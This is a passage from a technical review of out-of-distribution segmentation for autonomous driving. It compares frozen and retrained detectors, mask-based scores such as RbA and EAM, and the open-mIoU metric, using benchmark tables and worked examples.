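| Entropy | Fishyscapes LostAndFound | 41.31 / 37.69% | 55.25 / 7.52% |
| Entropy | SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | 80.13 / 17.43% | 82.08 / 12.91% |
| Entropy | SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | 94.14 / 0.41% | 94.47 / 0.24% |
| PEBAL | Fishyscapes LostAndFound | 58.81 / 4.76% | 63.99 / 3.74% |
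| PEBAL | SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | 53.10 / 36.74% | 78.53 / 17.89% |
| PEBAL | SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | 10.15 / 7.92% | 84.23 / 3.12% |

The frozen version did better in every comparison. The two SegmentMeIfYouCan sets have only 10 and 30 images, and the side block makes the system larger, which may explain part of the gain. But if freezing seriously weakened detection, at least one result in this table should have reflected that.

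Retraining is harder to justify for the small network LDN-121, because DenseHybrid lowered its mIoU on StreetHazards by two points. RPL kept the original mIoU of 65.0 and detected unknown objects slightly better, with an AP of 31.15 against DenseHybrid's 30.2 and an FPR95 of 8.22% against 13.0%.

Liu and colleagues also tested a version in which the side block classifies pixels as unknown by itself, without adding its output to the network's features. Both versions used the same outlier loss and left out the entropy term and the contrastive loss. On the Fishyscapes version of LostAndFound, AP fell from 56.85 to 32.57 and FPR95 rose from 4.52% to 17.18% with the independent classifier. It was also worse on the other four datasets, except for a slightly higher AP on RoadAnomaly (57.99 against 57.28). This is plausibly because the frozen head already contains a good description of the known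 classes, which a separate classifier has to learn again from the same images.

### The unknown estimation module

The case for freezing is stronger for foundation models, which are expensive to retrain. *A Likelihood Ratio-Based Approach to Segmenting Unknown Objects* starts from DINOv2, a large vision network trained on unlabelled images, and keeps it frozen while training a decoder and a classification head on Cityscapes. It then freezes these too and trains only a small unknown estimation module (UEM), using pasted COCO objects as outliers.

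The module exists because a model of known data alone is an unreliable guide. Earlier work on whole images had found that generative models can assign a higher likelihood to pictures from a different dataset than to the pictures they learned from. UEM therefore estimates two likelihoods from the DINOv2 features, p_out for outliers and p_in for known pixels in general, and combines them with the segmentation network's largest logit:

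score = log p_out − log p_in − max_k s_k

The sofa pixel's largest logit is 4. If the module's first two terms add up to 2, the pixel's score is −2. A clear road pixel with a largest logit of 12 and terms that add up to −3 scores −15. The two scores differ by 13, whereas the logits alone differ by 8. During training, the loss applies to the whole score, so the module learns to correct the segmentation network where its confidence is misleading.

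With an ordinary softmax classifier, the score is not strictly a likelihood ratio, because the last term should be the logarithm of the largest class probability, which includes the normalising sum over all classes. The derivation drops that sum because it doesn't change which class comes first, but the sum does change how pixels rank against each other. The sofa pixel and the pixel that matches every class badly both have a largest log-probability of −0.17, while their largest logits are 4 and −6. Dropping the sum probably helps detection, since it keeps information that the softmax discards.

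UEM adds 788,000 parameters to a network of 101 million, less than 1%, and the segmentation network keeps its mIoU of 82.8 on Cityscapes. The version with the highest average AP reached 92.86 AP on RoadAnomaly with an FPR95 of 8.95%, and 79.02 AP on the Fishyscapes version of LostAndFound with an FPR95 of 1.62%. One table lists 64.02 instead of 79.02. This is almost certainly a copying error, because 64.02 is the improvement over the AP of 15.00 that the score reaches without outlier training, and the next table lists it as that improvement.

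On RoadAnomaly, most of this performance evidently comes from DINOv2 rather than the module. When the same researchers retrained a DINOv2-based network with PEBAL's scoring function, they got an AP of 92.98 and an FPR95 of 7.13%, slightly better than UEM. On the small objects of LostAndFound, however, PEBAL's AP was only 51.11. PEBAL also changes the segmentation, and the researchers found the resulting loss of accuracy harder to limit with DINOv2 than with older backbones, though they give no figure.

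### What later methods really freeze

A paper can call its network frozen when only the backbone is. If the parts after the backbone are still trained, the predicted labels can change and the guarantee no longer holds.

In *Dual-Stream Adapters for Open-Set Segmentation in Driving Scenes*, Rai, Mancini and colleagues (2025) freeze a large vision transformer and train an adapter beside it. The adapter has two feature streams, one for known classes and one for unknown objects, and both draw repeatedly on the frozen transformer. The known stream goes to the decoder of Mask2Former, a network that predicts whole regions and classifies each one. A single layer turns the unknown stream into an anomaly map. The final score is the decoder's uncertainty plus a small multiple of that map.

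Training updates both the adapter and the decoder, so the labels come from weights that have changed. Rai and colleagues report that adding outlier supervision slightly lowered mIoU on the Cityscapes validation images, from 84.93 to 84.62. That loss of 0.31 is smaller than the 0.60 and 1.11 they list for RbA and EAM, two other methods built on Mask2Former.

Rai and colleagues' other results do support freezing the backbone. With a small transformer, training the entire network gave an average AP of 54.4 over five datasets, while the frozen backbone with dual-stream adapters gave 68.9. They attribute the difference to fine-tuning, which they think distorts the features the backbone learned in pretraining. The large version trains 133 million parameters, 38% fewer than the best earlier method's 216 million.

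Hölle and colleagues stay closer to UEM. They train three small layers on the features of a frozen DINOv2 to tell known pixels from pasted outliers. Such a classifier can be wildly overconfident about features unlike anything in its training data, so they have it estimate how much evidence there is for each answer. If e_out and e_in are the two amounts of evidence, the score is

(e_out + 1) / (e_in + 1)

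When an odd-looking pixel yields almost no evidence either way, say 0.01 for "unknown" and 0.0001 for "known", an ordinary classifier with the same outputs would put the odds at 100 to 1 in favour of "unknown". The evidential score is 1.01, which is effectively neutral. Over five datasets, this change raised average AP from 87.41 to 90.91 and lowered FPR95 from 4.41% to 2.50%. The largest improvement came on a version of LostAndFound full of boxes and pallets, which look little like the COCO objects used as training outliers. Hölle and colleagues also hoped to reduce how often rare known classes are mistaken for unknown objects.

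They say that their method maintains segmentation accuracy but report no mIoU. The claim follows from the design, since the detector doesn't change the labels. They also say that the extra computation is negligible, but that depends on the car already running DINOv2 for segmentation. If its segmentation network uses a different backbone, the detector needs a second large network.

Vision-language models provide another source of information outside the segmentation network. The usual choice is CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs to measure how well an image matches a phrase. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation* combines it with a fully frozen Mask2Former. The system fills in the outline of the region that Mask2Former labels as road and looks for holes. It crops each hole from the image and uses CLIP to compare the crop with phrases for the 19 Cityscapes classes. If no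 phrase matches with a confidence above 0.8, the system treats the hole as an unknown object. For the rest of the image, it uses a score from Maskomaly, an earlier method that also needs no training.

On the Fishyscapes version of LostAndFound, this raised AP from Maskomaly's 17.20 to 67.41, and to 75.01 with added phrases such as "an unexpected object on the road". The researchers call this the best AP on that dataset, but their comparison leaves out UEM, which has 79.02. On RoadAnomaly, where the objects are larger and more varied, AP rose only from 73.19 to 75.56, and FPR95 stayed at about 29%. They report no mIoU, but they don't need to, because the labels cannot have changed. The method is harder to transfer than it sounds because it depends on knowing which of Mask2Former's internal queries finds the road and which four tend to respond to anomalies. A newly trained Mask2Former may well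 arrange its queries differently.

VL-Anomaly, which He, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*, is a less clear case. It learns text prompts for the known classes and adds layers that align Mask2Former's features with CLIP's. He and colleagues state that the segmentation network and CLIP are frozen during fine-tuning, but they also describe optimising the prompts jointly with the segmentation model, and their training loss includes the standard segmentation loss. The alignment layers also modify the queries from which Mask2Former produces its regions, so the labels could change even if every original weight stayed fixed. He and colleagues do not report mIoU before and after fine-tuning, so the effect on known-class accuracy is unclear.

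Its detection results are also mixed. On the Fishyscapes version of LostAndFound, it improved AP from 46.0 to 69.5 over Mask2Anomaly, the method it builds on, but it also raised FPR95 from 4.4% to 8.4%. Speed fell from 8.3 to 6.7 images per second.

An add-on can also inherit a loss of accuracy from the method it is attached to. *OoDDINO* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) runs an object detector beside an existing anomaly segmentation method and uses another network to set one threshold inside the detected boxes and another outside them. This leaves the labels unchanged, but if the existing method retrained the segmentation network, the add-on does not recover the accuracy lost in retraining.

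### Rejected pixels and merged features

Freezing the network guarantees that its labels are unchanged before rejection, but the car has to drive using the labels that remain afterwards. RPL's FPR95 of 17.74% on RoadAnomaly means that it wrongly rejects about 177,000 of every million known pixels. Liu and colleagues call such false alarms "orthogonal to the problem of inlier segmentation accuracy", which is correct by their definition, but a car still has a problem when its road is marked unknown. False alarms are much rarer in familiar streets, where RPL wrongly rejected about 1,900 of 1.8 million pixels per Cityscapes image at one threshold. In both settings, mIoU is unchanged because the network is frozen, and it doesn't count these false alarms.

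A deeper objection to freezing the network is that its features may not separate unknown objects from known classes. Training on Cityscapes does not require a network to distinguish a golf cart from a car. If it produces identical features for both, every detector that reads those features must give both the same score. Retraining the network might separate them, which a side block cannot do.

The evidence suggests that such merging is incomplete in the backbone and increases towards the output. With the same frozen DeepLabv3+, AP on the Fishyscapes version of LostAndFound was 16.05 for a score read from the finished network and 70.61 with RPL, which reads the features before ASPP. Much of the information needed to recognise unknown objects was therefore already in the frozen network's features. Hölle and colleagues found something similar when they trained their detector on different layers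 of DINOv2. They tried six of the 24 layers, and the 16th and 21st worked best. The early layers captured too little about what objects are, and the last layer was less useful than the 16th and 21st.

But some objects remain hard to detect, including ones a car ought to notice, such as a loose tyre in the road. Hölle and colleagues' detector tends to miss tyres and parts of trailers because Cityscapes contains many of both as parts of known vehicles.

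Supporters of freezing reply that features from broad pretraining are much less likely to merge objects in this way, because DINOv2 was never trained to classify everything into 19 classes. UEM's results support this. On the same frozen DINOv2 features, a model of the known classes alone reached an AP of 15.00 on LostAndFound, the module's outlier likelihood alone reached 63.53, and the full score reached 79.02. The features already contained the information needed to separate known from unknown objects, and a few hundred thousand parameters were enough to extract it. These results show that DINOv2 can help reject objects outside the Cityscapes list, which is enough for crates, cows and sofas. They don't show that it would recognise something truly new, because its pretraining data probably included many objects like those in the tests.

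Not every car can run a large foundation model, and a detector attached to a smaller frozen network may perform worse. When Liu and colleagues attached RPL to MobileNet, a backbone designed for small devices, FPR95 on RoadAnomaly fell from 67.81% to 38.11%, still more than twice the rate with their largest backbone. MobileNet's labels did not change, but at the threshold that detects 95% of anomalous pixels, the detector would have rejected more than a third of the known pixels as unknown.

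## The case for classifying regions instead of pixels

A network that classifies each pixel separately can put two neighbouring pixels of the same sofa on opposite sides of the rejection threshold. Supporters of mask classification want the network to outline whole regions, such as the road or a car, and then classify each one. They argue that the network then separates unknown objects from known ones fairly well after ordinary training. A developer can then improve rejection by adjusting a tiny part of the network, which hardly changes the labels of known classes.

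### How Mask2Former labels a pixel

Almost all of this work builds on Mask2Former, a 2022 network designed for ordinary segmentation. Its backbone extracts features from the image, and a pixel decoder turns them into a list of numbers for each pixel. A transformer decoder starts from 100 object queries, which are further lists of numbers that the network learns in training, and refines them using the image features and one another. Each refined query n then gives two predictions:

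- a mask M_n(x), which is a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel x, computed by multiplying the query's numbers with the pixel's and applying a sigmoid
- class probabilities P_n(k), from a softmax over the known classes and an extra option, "no object"

The score of class k at pixel x adds up the contributions of all the queries:

L_k(x) = Σ_n P_n(k) · M_n(x)

Each pixel gets the label with the highest score. On a car pixel, one query might have a mask value of 0.98 and a probability of 0.95 for "car", which adds 0.93 to the car score. On a sofa pixel, the mask values of the car and road queries might be only 0.04 and 0.06. Unlike softmax probabilities, the class scores at a pixel don't have to sum to one, so all of them can be close to zero. With rejection off, the sofa pixel still gets the label "road".

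During training, a matching step pairs each true region with the query whose mask and class fit it best. The loss moves that query's mask towards the region and its class probabilities towards the correct class, and trains the unpaired queries to predict "no object". In scene parsing, a true region is all the pixels of one class in the image, so a query that has begun to specialise in roads tends to be paired with roads again.

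### Queries as yes-or-no classifiers

Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022), in *RbA*, tested how far this specialisation goes. They ran a Cityscapes-trained Mask2Former on BDD100K, another street dataset, and counted how often each query predicted a class with more than 98% confidence. For each class, a single query dominated these predictions.

For each class, they then removed every query except its specialist and measured the class's IoU on Cityscapes. Most classes scored about as well as they had with all 100 queries, but IoU dropped for rare classes such as train, truck and bus. The drop was slightly smaller when the queries could still exchange information in the decoder before the removal, so these classes evidently depend on more than one query. For the rest, the network behaves much like a set of separate binary classifiers, one for each class.

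*Maskomaly* (2023) also treats each mask as a yes-or-no classifier and counts a pixel as anomalous if it lies outside every known-class mask. But the separation is incomplete. *iFAN* (2026), which studies a related network on everyday photographs, notes that training does not suppress the masks of unpaired queries, so several queries can keep plausible masks for the same object.

The spare queries also matter for rejection. *On Advantages of Mask-level Recognition for Outlier-aware Segmentation* (Grcić, Šarić and Šegvić, 2023) compares a network with 19 queries, one per class, to one with 100. On the Fishyscapes version of LostAndFound, AP was 33.5 with 19 queries and 52.0 with 100, while mIoU differed by only 0.7 points. Having 19 independent classifiers would not explain the gain in AP.

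### The "rejected by all" score

If each class has its own yes-or-no classifier, an unknown object is one that all of them reject. Nayal and colleagues first squash each class score into a probability with the tanh function. They then assume that the classes exclude one another, so the probability that a pixel belongs to any known class is the sum of the separate probabilities. The probability that it belongs to none is

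1 − Σ_k tanh(L_k)

Dropping the constant 1, which does not affect how pixels rank, gives the "rejected by all" score:

RbA = −Σ_k tanh(L_k)

Consider three pixels in a network with only two classes, road and sidewalk:

| Pixel | Class scores | Negative of the largest score | RbA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 1, 0 | −1.00 | −0.76 |
| Boundary between road and sidewalk | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.92 |
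| Unknown object | 0.05, 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.10 |

Both scores rank the unknown object as the most suspicious. But the maximum-logit score ranks the boundary pixel as more suspicious than the clear one, which is how false alarms appear along the edges of known regions. RbA ranks the boundary pixel as the least suspicious of the three, partly because of the tanh squashing. Without it, the clear and boundary pixels would tie at −1.

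The assumption that classes exclude one another is reasonable for labels, since no pixel is both road and sidewalk, but it fits poorly with the idea of independent classifiers. If the classifiers' outputs were statistically independent, the probability that all of them reject a pixel would be the product of their separate rejection probabilities. That product is 0.24 for the clear pixel, 0.29 for the boundary and 0.90 for the unknown object, so the boundary again looks slightly more like an unknown object than the clear pixel does. RbA is better understood as a way to rank pixels than as a true probability, because two classes with scores of 1 would give 1 − 1.52 = −0.52.

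Adding up weak scores also helps with ambiguous background, where several classes each get a low score. But it could cause the model to miss an unknown object that looks slightly like many known classes. Five class scores of 0.2 give an RbA of −0.99, lower than that of the clear road pixel.

### RbA's results and their cost

To improve the score, Nayal and colleagues fine-tuned only the small layers that turn refined queries into masks and classes, which hold 0.21% of the network's weights. They pasted objects from a fixed set of 300 COCO images into about a tenth of the training images and trained for 2,000 steps. The added loss lowers all class scores on the pasted pixels.

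| Score | Outlier training | mIoU | RoadAnomaly, AP / FPR95 | Fishyscapes LostAndFound, AP / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | No | 82.25 | 77.31 / 16.90% | 58.52 / 22.14% |
| RbA | No | 82.25 | 78.45 / 11.83% | 60.96 / 10.63% |
| RbA | Yes | 82.20 | 85.42 / 6.92% | 70.81 / 6.30% |

The first two rows use the same network. Switching to RbA raised AP by only one or two points but cut false alarms by about a third on one dataset and half on the other. Fine-tuning then added seven to ten points of AP. It also lowered mIoU by 0.05 points, a change too small to distinguish from the variation between training runs.

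Other reports give larger losses of accuracy, including the 0.60 points in the dual-stream adapter comparison. *A Likelihood Ratio-Based Approach to Segmenting Unknown Objects*, which shares two authors with *RbA*, refers to a loss of at least one point. Different settings may explain the gap, since Nayal and colleagues found that pasting outliers into more images lowers mIoU by about a point. They had also accepted some loss before fine-tuning by using one decoder layer instead of nine.

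Some kinds of retraining also reduce a mask-based network's accuracy on known classes. When Nayal and colleagues trained the same network with PEBAL's loss, its mIoU fell by almost seven points.

### Masks or a better backbone?

RbA uses a modern transformer backbone, while many earlier methods used older convolutional ones, so comparing them doesn't show how much the masks contribute. Grcić and colleagues separated the effect of the masks from that of the backbone by building both a per-pixel classifier and Mask2Former on the same two backbones, Swin-L (a large transformer) and ResNet-50 (a smaller convolutional network). None of these networks had trained on outliers.

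| Backbone | Classifies | Fishyscapes LostAndFound, AP / FPR95 | Cityscapes mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Pixels | 1.3 / 64.0% | 79.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Regions | 20.8 / 22.7% | 79.4 |
| Swin-L | Pixels | 2.5 / 56.7% | 83.2 |
| Swin-L | Regions | 52.0 / 20.5% | 83.5 |

With either backbone, classifying regions greatly improved rejection and barely changed mIoU. The size of the gain is less certain because the per-pixel results are unusually poor, with an AP far below the 40.34 that Liu and colleagues got from a plain softmax score.

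A good backbone is still necessary. In *Mask2Anomaly*, Rai, Cermelli and colleagues (2023) found that a plain Mask2Former with ResNet-50 reached an AP of only 10.60 on this dataset, with an FPR95 of 89.35%. With Swin-S, a small transformer, the figures were 30.96 and 36.78%. Predicting whole regions also does not guarantee that the network finds whole unknown objects. Averaged over three datasets, plain Mask2Former's object-level F1 score was 9.96, compared with 44.71 for DenseHybrid, which classifies pixels.

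### EAM and objects outside every mask

Grcić and colleagues' own method, EAM, computes an anomaly score for each region before combining the regions at a pixel:

EAM(x) = −Σ_n M_n(x) · max_k P_n(k)

Suppose the road query and the sidewalk query each have a mask value of 0.5 at a boundary pixel, and each assigns probability 1 to its class. Taking the largest class score gives −0.5, as before. EAM adds 0.5 from each query and gives −1, the same as for a clear road pixel. EAM therefore avoids boundary false alarms in much the same way as RbA.

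EAM's outlier training needs no new loss. Grcić and colleagues paste objects from ADE20K into street images and label them void, which places them outside every true region. The ordinary mask loss then penalises any query that is paired with a true region but whose mask covers a pasted object. A per-pixel network would learn nothing from the pasted objects, because its loss skips void pixels.

On the Fishyscapes validation images from LostAndFound, AP was 81.5 with outlier training and 52.0 without it, and FPR95 was 4.2% compared with 20.5%. Grcić and colleagues report an mIoU of 83.5 for both versions. But the outlier-trained version also learned from Mapillary Vistas, a second collection of labelled street images, and this extra data may have hidden a drop from retraining like the 1.11 points in the dual-stream adapter comparison.

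### Mask2Anomaly and attention outside the mask

At each decoder layer, Mask2Former restricts each query's attention to the pixels its mask covered in the previous layer. This speeds up training, but an unknown object in the background may get little attention from any query. Mask2Anomaly adds a second attention term for the pixels outside the mask. With ResNet-50, this change raised AP on the Fishyscapes version of LostAndFound from 10.60 to 32.35, and mIoU on Cityscapes from 77.42 to 80.45.

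The method then trains on pasted COCO objects. Its anomaly score is 1 − max_k L_k, and the outlier loss moves this score towards 0 on known pixels and above 0.75 on pasted ones. The published loss omits the 1, presumably by mistake, since without it the loss would also lower the class scores of known pixels. After this training, mIoU was 78.88.

Rai and colleagues point out that this is still 1.46 points higher than the plain Mask2Former. It is also 1.57 points lower than the same network before outlier training, a larger drop than entropy training caused in DeepLabv3+. The improved attention therefore raised accuracy more than outlier training lowered it. A developer who cared only about accuracy on known classes could keep the new attention and skip the outlier training.

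On StreetHazards, Mask2Anomaly reached an mIoU of 72.3 and an AP of 58.1, compared with 63.0 and 30.2 for DenseHybrid. Its open-mIoU was also higher, at 59.8 against 45.8. Mask2Anomaly used a much larger backbone in this test, so masks may account for only part of the difference.

A last step sets the anomaly score to zero wherever the network confidently recognises background such as sky, buildings or vegetation, but not on the road. On the Fishyscapes version of LostAndFound, this lowered FPR95 from 24.07% to 9.46%. Delić, Grcić and Šegvić (2024), in *Outlier detection by ensembling uncertainty with negative objectness*, criticise the step for assuming that unknown objects appear only on the road. If a deer stands on a grass verge and the network's vegetation mask covers it, the step suppresses the warning until the deer reaches the road.

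### Mask methods since 2025

Recent work has kept the mask architecture and looked for better measures of uncertainty. In Mask2Former, a mask value of 0.5 can mean that a pixel lies on an edge or that the network has learned nothing relevant to it. Schmidt, Körner and colleagues (2025), in *Prior2Former*, separate these cases by predicting two amounts of evidence, α that the pixel belongs to the mask and β that it does not. The mask value and the uncertainty are then

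M = α / (α + β) and U = −(α + β)

An edge pixel with α and β both at 50 has a mask value of 0.5 and an uncertainty of −100. An unfamiliar pixel with both at 1.1 has the same mask value but a much higher uncertainty of −2.2.

Prior2Former trains without outliers. Schmidt and colleagues argue that outlier exposure shows a network in advance what unknown objects look like, and that this helps on common benchmarks because their test objects resemble the training outliers. They report that Prior2Former performs strongly on known classes and ranks first among methods that use no outlier data on OoDIS, a benchmark for separating individual unknown objects.

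Other papers have extended mask-based methods to new inputs. *Multi-modality Anomaly Segmentation on the Road* (2025) builds on Mask2Anomaly and adds MaskCLIP, which applies CLIP to parts of an image. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025), a dataset for finding unknown objects in laser scans, uses a mask network for all its baselines. It cites the success of masks on camera images as a reason, but it has no per-pixel baseline, so it can't show that the advantage carries over to laser scans.

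### When a whole region is wrong

A network that classifies regions can also get a whole region wrong at once. *A Likelihood Ratio-Based Approach* argues that wrongly rejecting one mask adds many false alarms, and that the damage is visible in tests with small unknown objects.

Classifying regions could plausibly cause a network to reject a whole known object at once. Suppose it outlines a bus perfectly but gives the region a probability of 0.4 for "bus" and 0.6 for "no object". Every pixel of the bus then has the same low class score, so a threshold that rejects one rejects them all. The choice of anomaly score matters when the network confuses known classes. If it gives the region a probability of 0.5 for "bus" and 0.5 for "truck", EAM gives every pixel −0.5, which looks suspicious, while RbA gives −0.92, which looks less so.

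The paper's own comparison only weakly supports the objection. The table shows the range of results across three versions of UEM, the per-pixel method the paper proposes.

| Method | Classifies | FPR95, SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacles | FPR95, Fishyscapes LostAndFound | FPR95, SegmentMeIfYouCan anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | Regions | 0.50% | 6.30% | 11.60% |
| EAM | Regions | 0.52% | 4.20% | 4.09% |
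| Mask2Anomaly | Regions | 0.20% | 4.36% | 14.63% |
| UEM | Pixels | 0.10–0.40% | 1.62–6.04% | 4.70–11.30% |
| PEBAL | Pixels | 12.68% | 4.76% | 40.82% |

The unknown objects are mostly small in the first two tests and often large in the third. UEM's best versions have the fewest false alarms on small objects, but RbA and Mask2Anomaly have their highest false-alarm rates on the test with large objects, the opposite of what the objection would imply. PEBAL, a per-pixel method, does far worse. Unknown pixels are so rare in the obstacle test that even at an FPR95 of 0.5%, false alarms outnumber the unknown pixels caught.

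Object-level scores are also evidence against the objection, because they penalise false regions. On the obstacle test, RbA's mean F1 was 60.9, compared with 50.7 for DenseHybrid and 48.5 for entropy training.

The evidence is stronger for the opposite mistake, in which a known-class mask covers an unknown object. On the Fishyscapes test images from LostAndFound, EAM's FPR95 was 39.2% even after outlier training, although its AP of 63.5 was high for the time. Grcić and colleagues saw the same pattern on the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomalies before outlier training. Catching 95% of unknown pixels meant rejecting 93.9% of known ones, but catching 90% meant rejecting only 20%. They suspect the network occasionally labels an unknown object as a known class with high confidence.

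A few unknown objects mistaken for known classes can sharply raise FPR95, the false positive rate when 95% of unknown pixels are detected. If a test set has 10,000 unknown pixels and the network classifies a 600-pixel sofa as a car, detecting all the other unknown pixels reaches only 94%. The threshold then has to drop until it flags part of the sofa, along with any ordinary street pixels whose anomaly scores are at least as high.

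Small objects seem especially easy to miss without outlier training. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation* notes that Maskomaly detects them poorly and adds a search for holes in the road for this reason.

Delić and colleagues instead add an outlier class to Mask2Former's region classifier. Their method, UNO, scores each region by the probability of that class minus the largest known-class probability, and combines the regions at each pixel as EAM does. The outlier probability alone marks some known objects as unknown, the mistake described in the objection. It had an FPR95 of 19.8% on RoadAnomaly, and subtracting the largest known-class probability lowered this to 7.4%.

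UNO had an FPR95 of 2.7% on the Fishyscapes test images where EAM had 39.2%. Its AP on those images was 74.8, and its mIoU on Cityscapes was 83.7. This version of UNO was trained with objects pasted from real photographs. When Delić and colleagues instead used artificial outliers from a generative model, mIoU barely changed, at 83.5, but FPR95 on the same test images rose to 55.1%.

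## The case that closed-set accuracy misses most of the cost

In the Fishyscapes test, the version of UNO trained on artificial outliers wrongly rejected more than half of the known pixels, while the other version rejected fewer than 3%. Their mIoU scores on Cityscapes are only 0.2 points apart, so comparing those scores alone would miss this difference.

Grcić and Šegvić argue that the usual way of reporting results hides this kind of harm. A typical paper scores segmentation and detection separately, and readers judge the harm from rejection by the small drop in mIoU. But a car needs a single map, in which the detector has already overwritten some of the segmentation network's labels. A false alarm deletes a correct label, and an unknown object that the detector misses keeps a wrong one. Neither mistake affects closed-set accuracy, so Grcić and Šegvić score the combined map.

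### How open-IoU counts mistakes

Their measure needs test images with labels for all K known classes and for unknown objects. They choose the threshold that catches 95% of unknown pixels on held-out data, then reject every test pixel whose anomaly score exceeds it. For each known class k they compute

open-IoU_k = TP_k / (TP_k + FP_k + FN_k)

Open-mIoU averages the ordinary IoU formula over the K known classes but counts more errors. FP_k also includes unknown pixels that the system labels k, and FN_k also includes pixels of class k that it rejects.

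Grcić and Šegvić leave the unknown class out of the average so that a perfect detector gives an open-mIoU equal to the closed-set mIoU. In the toy scene, the IoUs for road, sidewalk and car were 0.871, 0.692 and 1, which average to 0.854. Including a perfect detector's IoU of 1 for unknown objects would raise the average to 0.891, even though no known pixel was labeled better.

In a larger scene, the network labels 900 road pixels correctly, misses 100, and labels 50 pixels of other known classes as road. The IoU for road is 900/1,050, or 0.857. A detector then wrongly rejects 90 of the correctly labeled road pixels and misses 10 pixels of a crate, which keep the label "road". The network's weights haven't changed, but the open-IoU for road falls to 810/1,060, or 0.764.

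| Errors counted | Correct | Missed | False | IoU for road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation errors only | 900 | 100 | 50 | 0.857 |
| Plus 10 crate pixels labelled road | 900 | 100 | 60 | 0.849 |
| Plus 90 road pixels rejected | 810 | 190 | 50 | 0.771 |
| Plus both | 810 | 190 | 60 | 0.764 |

The false rejections alone lower the IoU by 0.086, and the missed crate pixels alone lower it by 0.008. The total drop is 0.093, slightly less than the sum, because both kinds of error enter the same fraction. Closed-set accuracy would stay at 0.857 in every case.

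Rejection can also raise the score. Suppose the detector also rejects 30 of the 50 pixels that the network wrongly labelled as road. With 30 fewer false positives, road's open-IoU rises from 0.764 to 0.786. Those pixels already counted as misses for their true classes, so rejecting them doesn't lower those classes' scores. A detector that rejects mostly the network's mistakes can therefore lower the score only slightly, even if it raises many false alarms.

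### The StreetHazards comparison

Grcić and Šegvić tested the measure on the simulated StreetHazards images. The table gives seven of the methods they compared. ODIN is a variant of the softmax score that slightly alters the image and then rescales the logits. The outlier head is an extra output that learns to tell outliers from known pixels.

| Method | AP | FPR95 | Closed-set mIoU | Open-mIoU | Gap |
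|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 7.5 | 27.9% | 65.0 | 35.1 | 29.9 |
| ODIN | 7.0 | 28.7% | 65.0 | 28.8 | 36.2 |
| Energy | 12.9 | 18.2% | 63.3 | 42.7 | 20.6 |
| Outlier exposure | 14.6 | 17.7% | 61.7 | 43.8 | 17.9 |
| Outlier head | 19.7 | 56.2% | 66.6 | 33.9 | 32.7 |
| Outlier head × softmax | 18.8 | 30.9% | 66.6 | 43.6 | 23.0 |
| DenseHybrid | 30.2 | 13.0% | 63.0 | 45.8 | 17.2 |

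(The published table prints a gap of 29.9 for the energy score, but its own columns give 63.3 − 42.7 = 20.6. The wrong figure matches the gap for the softmax score, so it is probably a copying error. Rai and colleagues later listed the same closed and open scores for the energy method.)

DenseHybrid has lower closed-set accuracy than both the softmax score and the outlier head combined with softmax, but it ranks first of the three with rejection on. The combined outlier head stays ahead of the plain softmax score in both rankings, but the new order would change a developer's choice. Outlier exposure moves even further, from the lowest closed-set accuracy in the table to the second-highest open-mIoU.

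In DenseHybrid's results, closed-set accuracy reflects only roughly a tenth of the total loss in mIoU. The original network scored 65.0. Retraining it on pasted outliers lowered closed-set mIoU by 2.0 points, and counting the detector's mistakes lowered the score by another 17.2. The 2.0-point loss was justified on this dataset, because detecting outliers with the softmax score, which doesn't change the network's class predictions, gives a final mIoU 10.7 points lower than DenseHybrid's.

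Detection scores don't always reveal the problem either. The plain outlier head has a slightly higher AP than the combined version and the same closed-set accuracy, but its open-mIoU is almost ten points lower. A researcher who compared only AP and closed-set mIoU would pick the wrong one. FPR95 does show a difference, at 56.2% for the plain version and 30.9% for the combined one. But FPR95 isn't enough by itself, because the softmax score has a lower FPR95 than the combined outlier head and still loses more accuracy. This probably depends partly on which classes the false alarms fall in, since open-mIoU weights every class equally, and on how many of the rejected pixels were already misclassified.

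Grcić and Šegvić found much larger gaps on everyday photographs from COCO. They trained networks on 20 classes and treated the others as unknown, with 113 unknown classes in one test and 60 in the other. In the first test, the closed-set models reached an mIoU of more than 90%, but the best open-mIoU was 41.0%. In the second, the closed-set models reached more than 75%, and the best open-mIoU was 16.3%. These tests are deliberately hard. An unknown zebra looks a lot like a known horse, and the training and test photographs differ in other ways too.

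Later methods have narrowed the gap between closed-set accuracy and open-mIoU on StreetHazards. The test images come from two simulated towns, and Rai and colleagues describe setting the threshold in one town and measuring open-mIoU in the other. In a supplement, Liu and colleagues report open-mIoU of 58.14 and 54.38 for RPL in the two towns, compared with 46.1 and 45.3 for DenseHybrid. RPL's average, weighted by the number of images, is about 57, roughly eight points below its closed-set accuracy, which stays at 65.0.

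Mask2Anomaly, which has a larger backbone, has a higher open-mIoU of 59.8, but that is 12.5 points below its closed-set accuracy. The open-mIoU matters more than the gap to someone choosing a system to install, because a weak segmentation network can have a small gap if its closed-set accuracy is already low.

RPL is perhaps the best evidence for Grcić and Šegvić's argument. The softmax score, ODIN and RPL all have a closed-set accuracy of 65.0, apparently with the same trained network, but their open-mIoU ranges from 28.8 to about 57.

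### Are false rejections a segmentation problem?

Liu and colleagues call false alarms "orthogonal" to segmentation accuracy and would not count them against the segmentation network. The network still classifies the pixel as road, and a developer can recover that label by changing the threshold or replacing the detector. But if retraining the network changes the label, the developer can recover the original only if someone kept the old network.

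That distinction is useful for finding which part of a system to repair, but less so for deciding whether the system is fit to drive, as Liu and colleagues' own counts show. They trained four versions of RPL and applied each to the Cityscapes validation images, rejecting every pixel with an energy above zero. Each image has about 1.8 million scored pixels.

| Version of RPL | Weight of the outlier loss | False rejections per image | Share of pixels |
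|---|---|---|---|
| With contrastive loss | 0.05 | 1,949 | 0.11% |
| Without | 0.05 | 4,361 | 0.24% |
| Without | 0.10 | 10,785 | 0.60% |
| Without | 0.15 | 19,837 | 1.10% |

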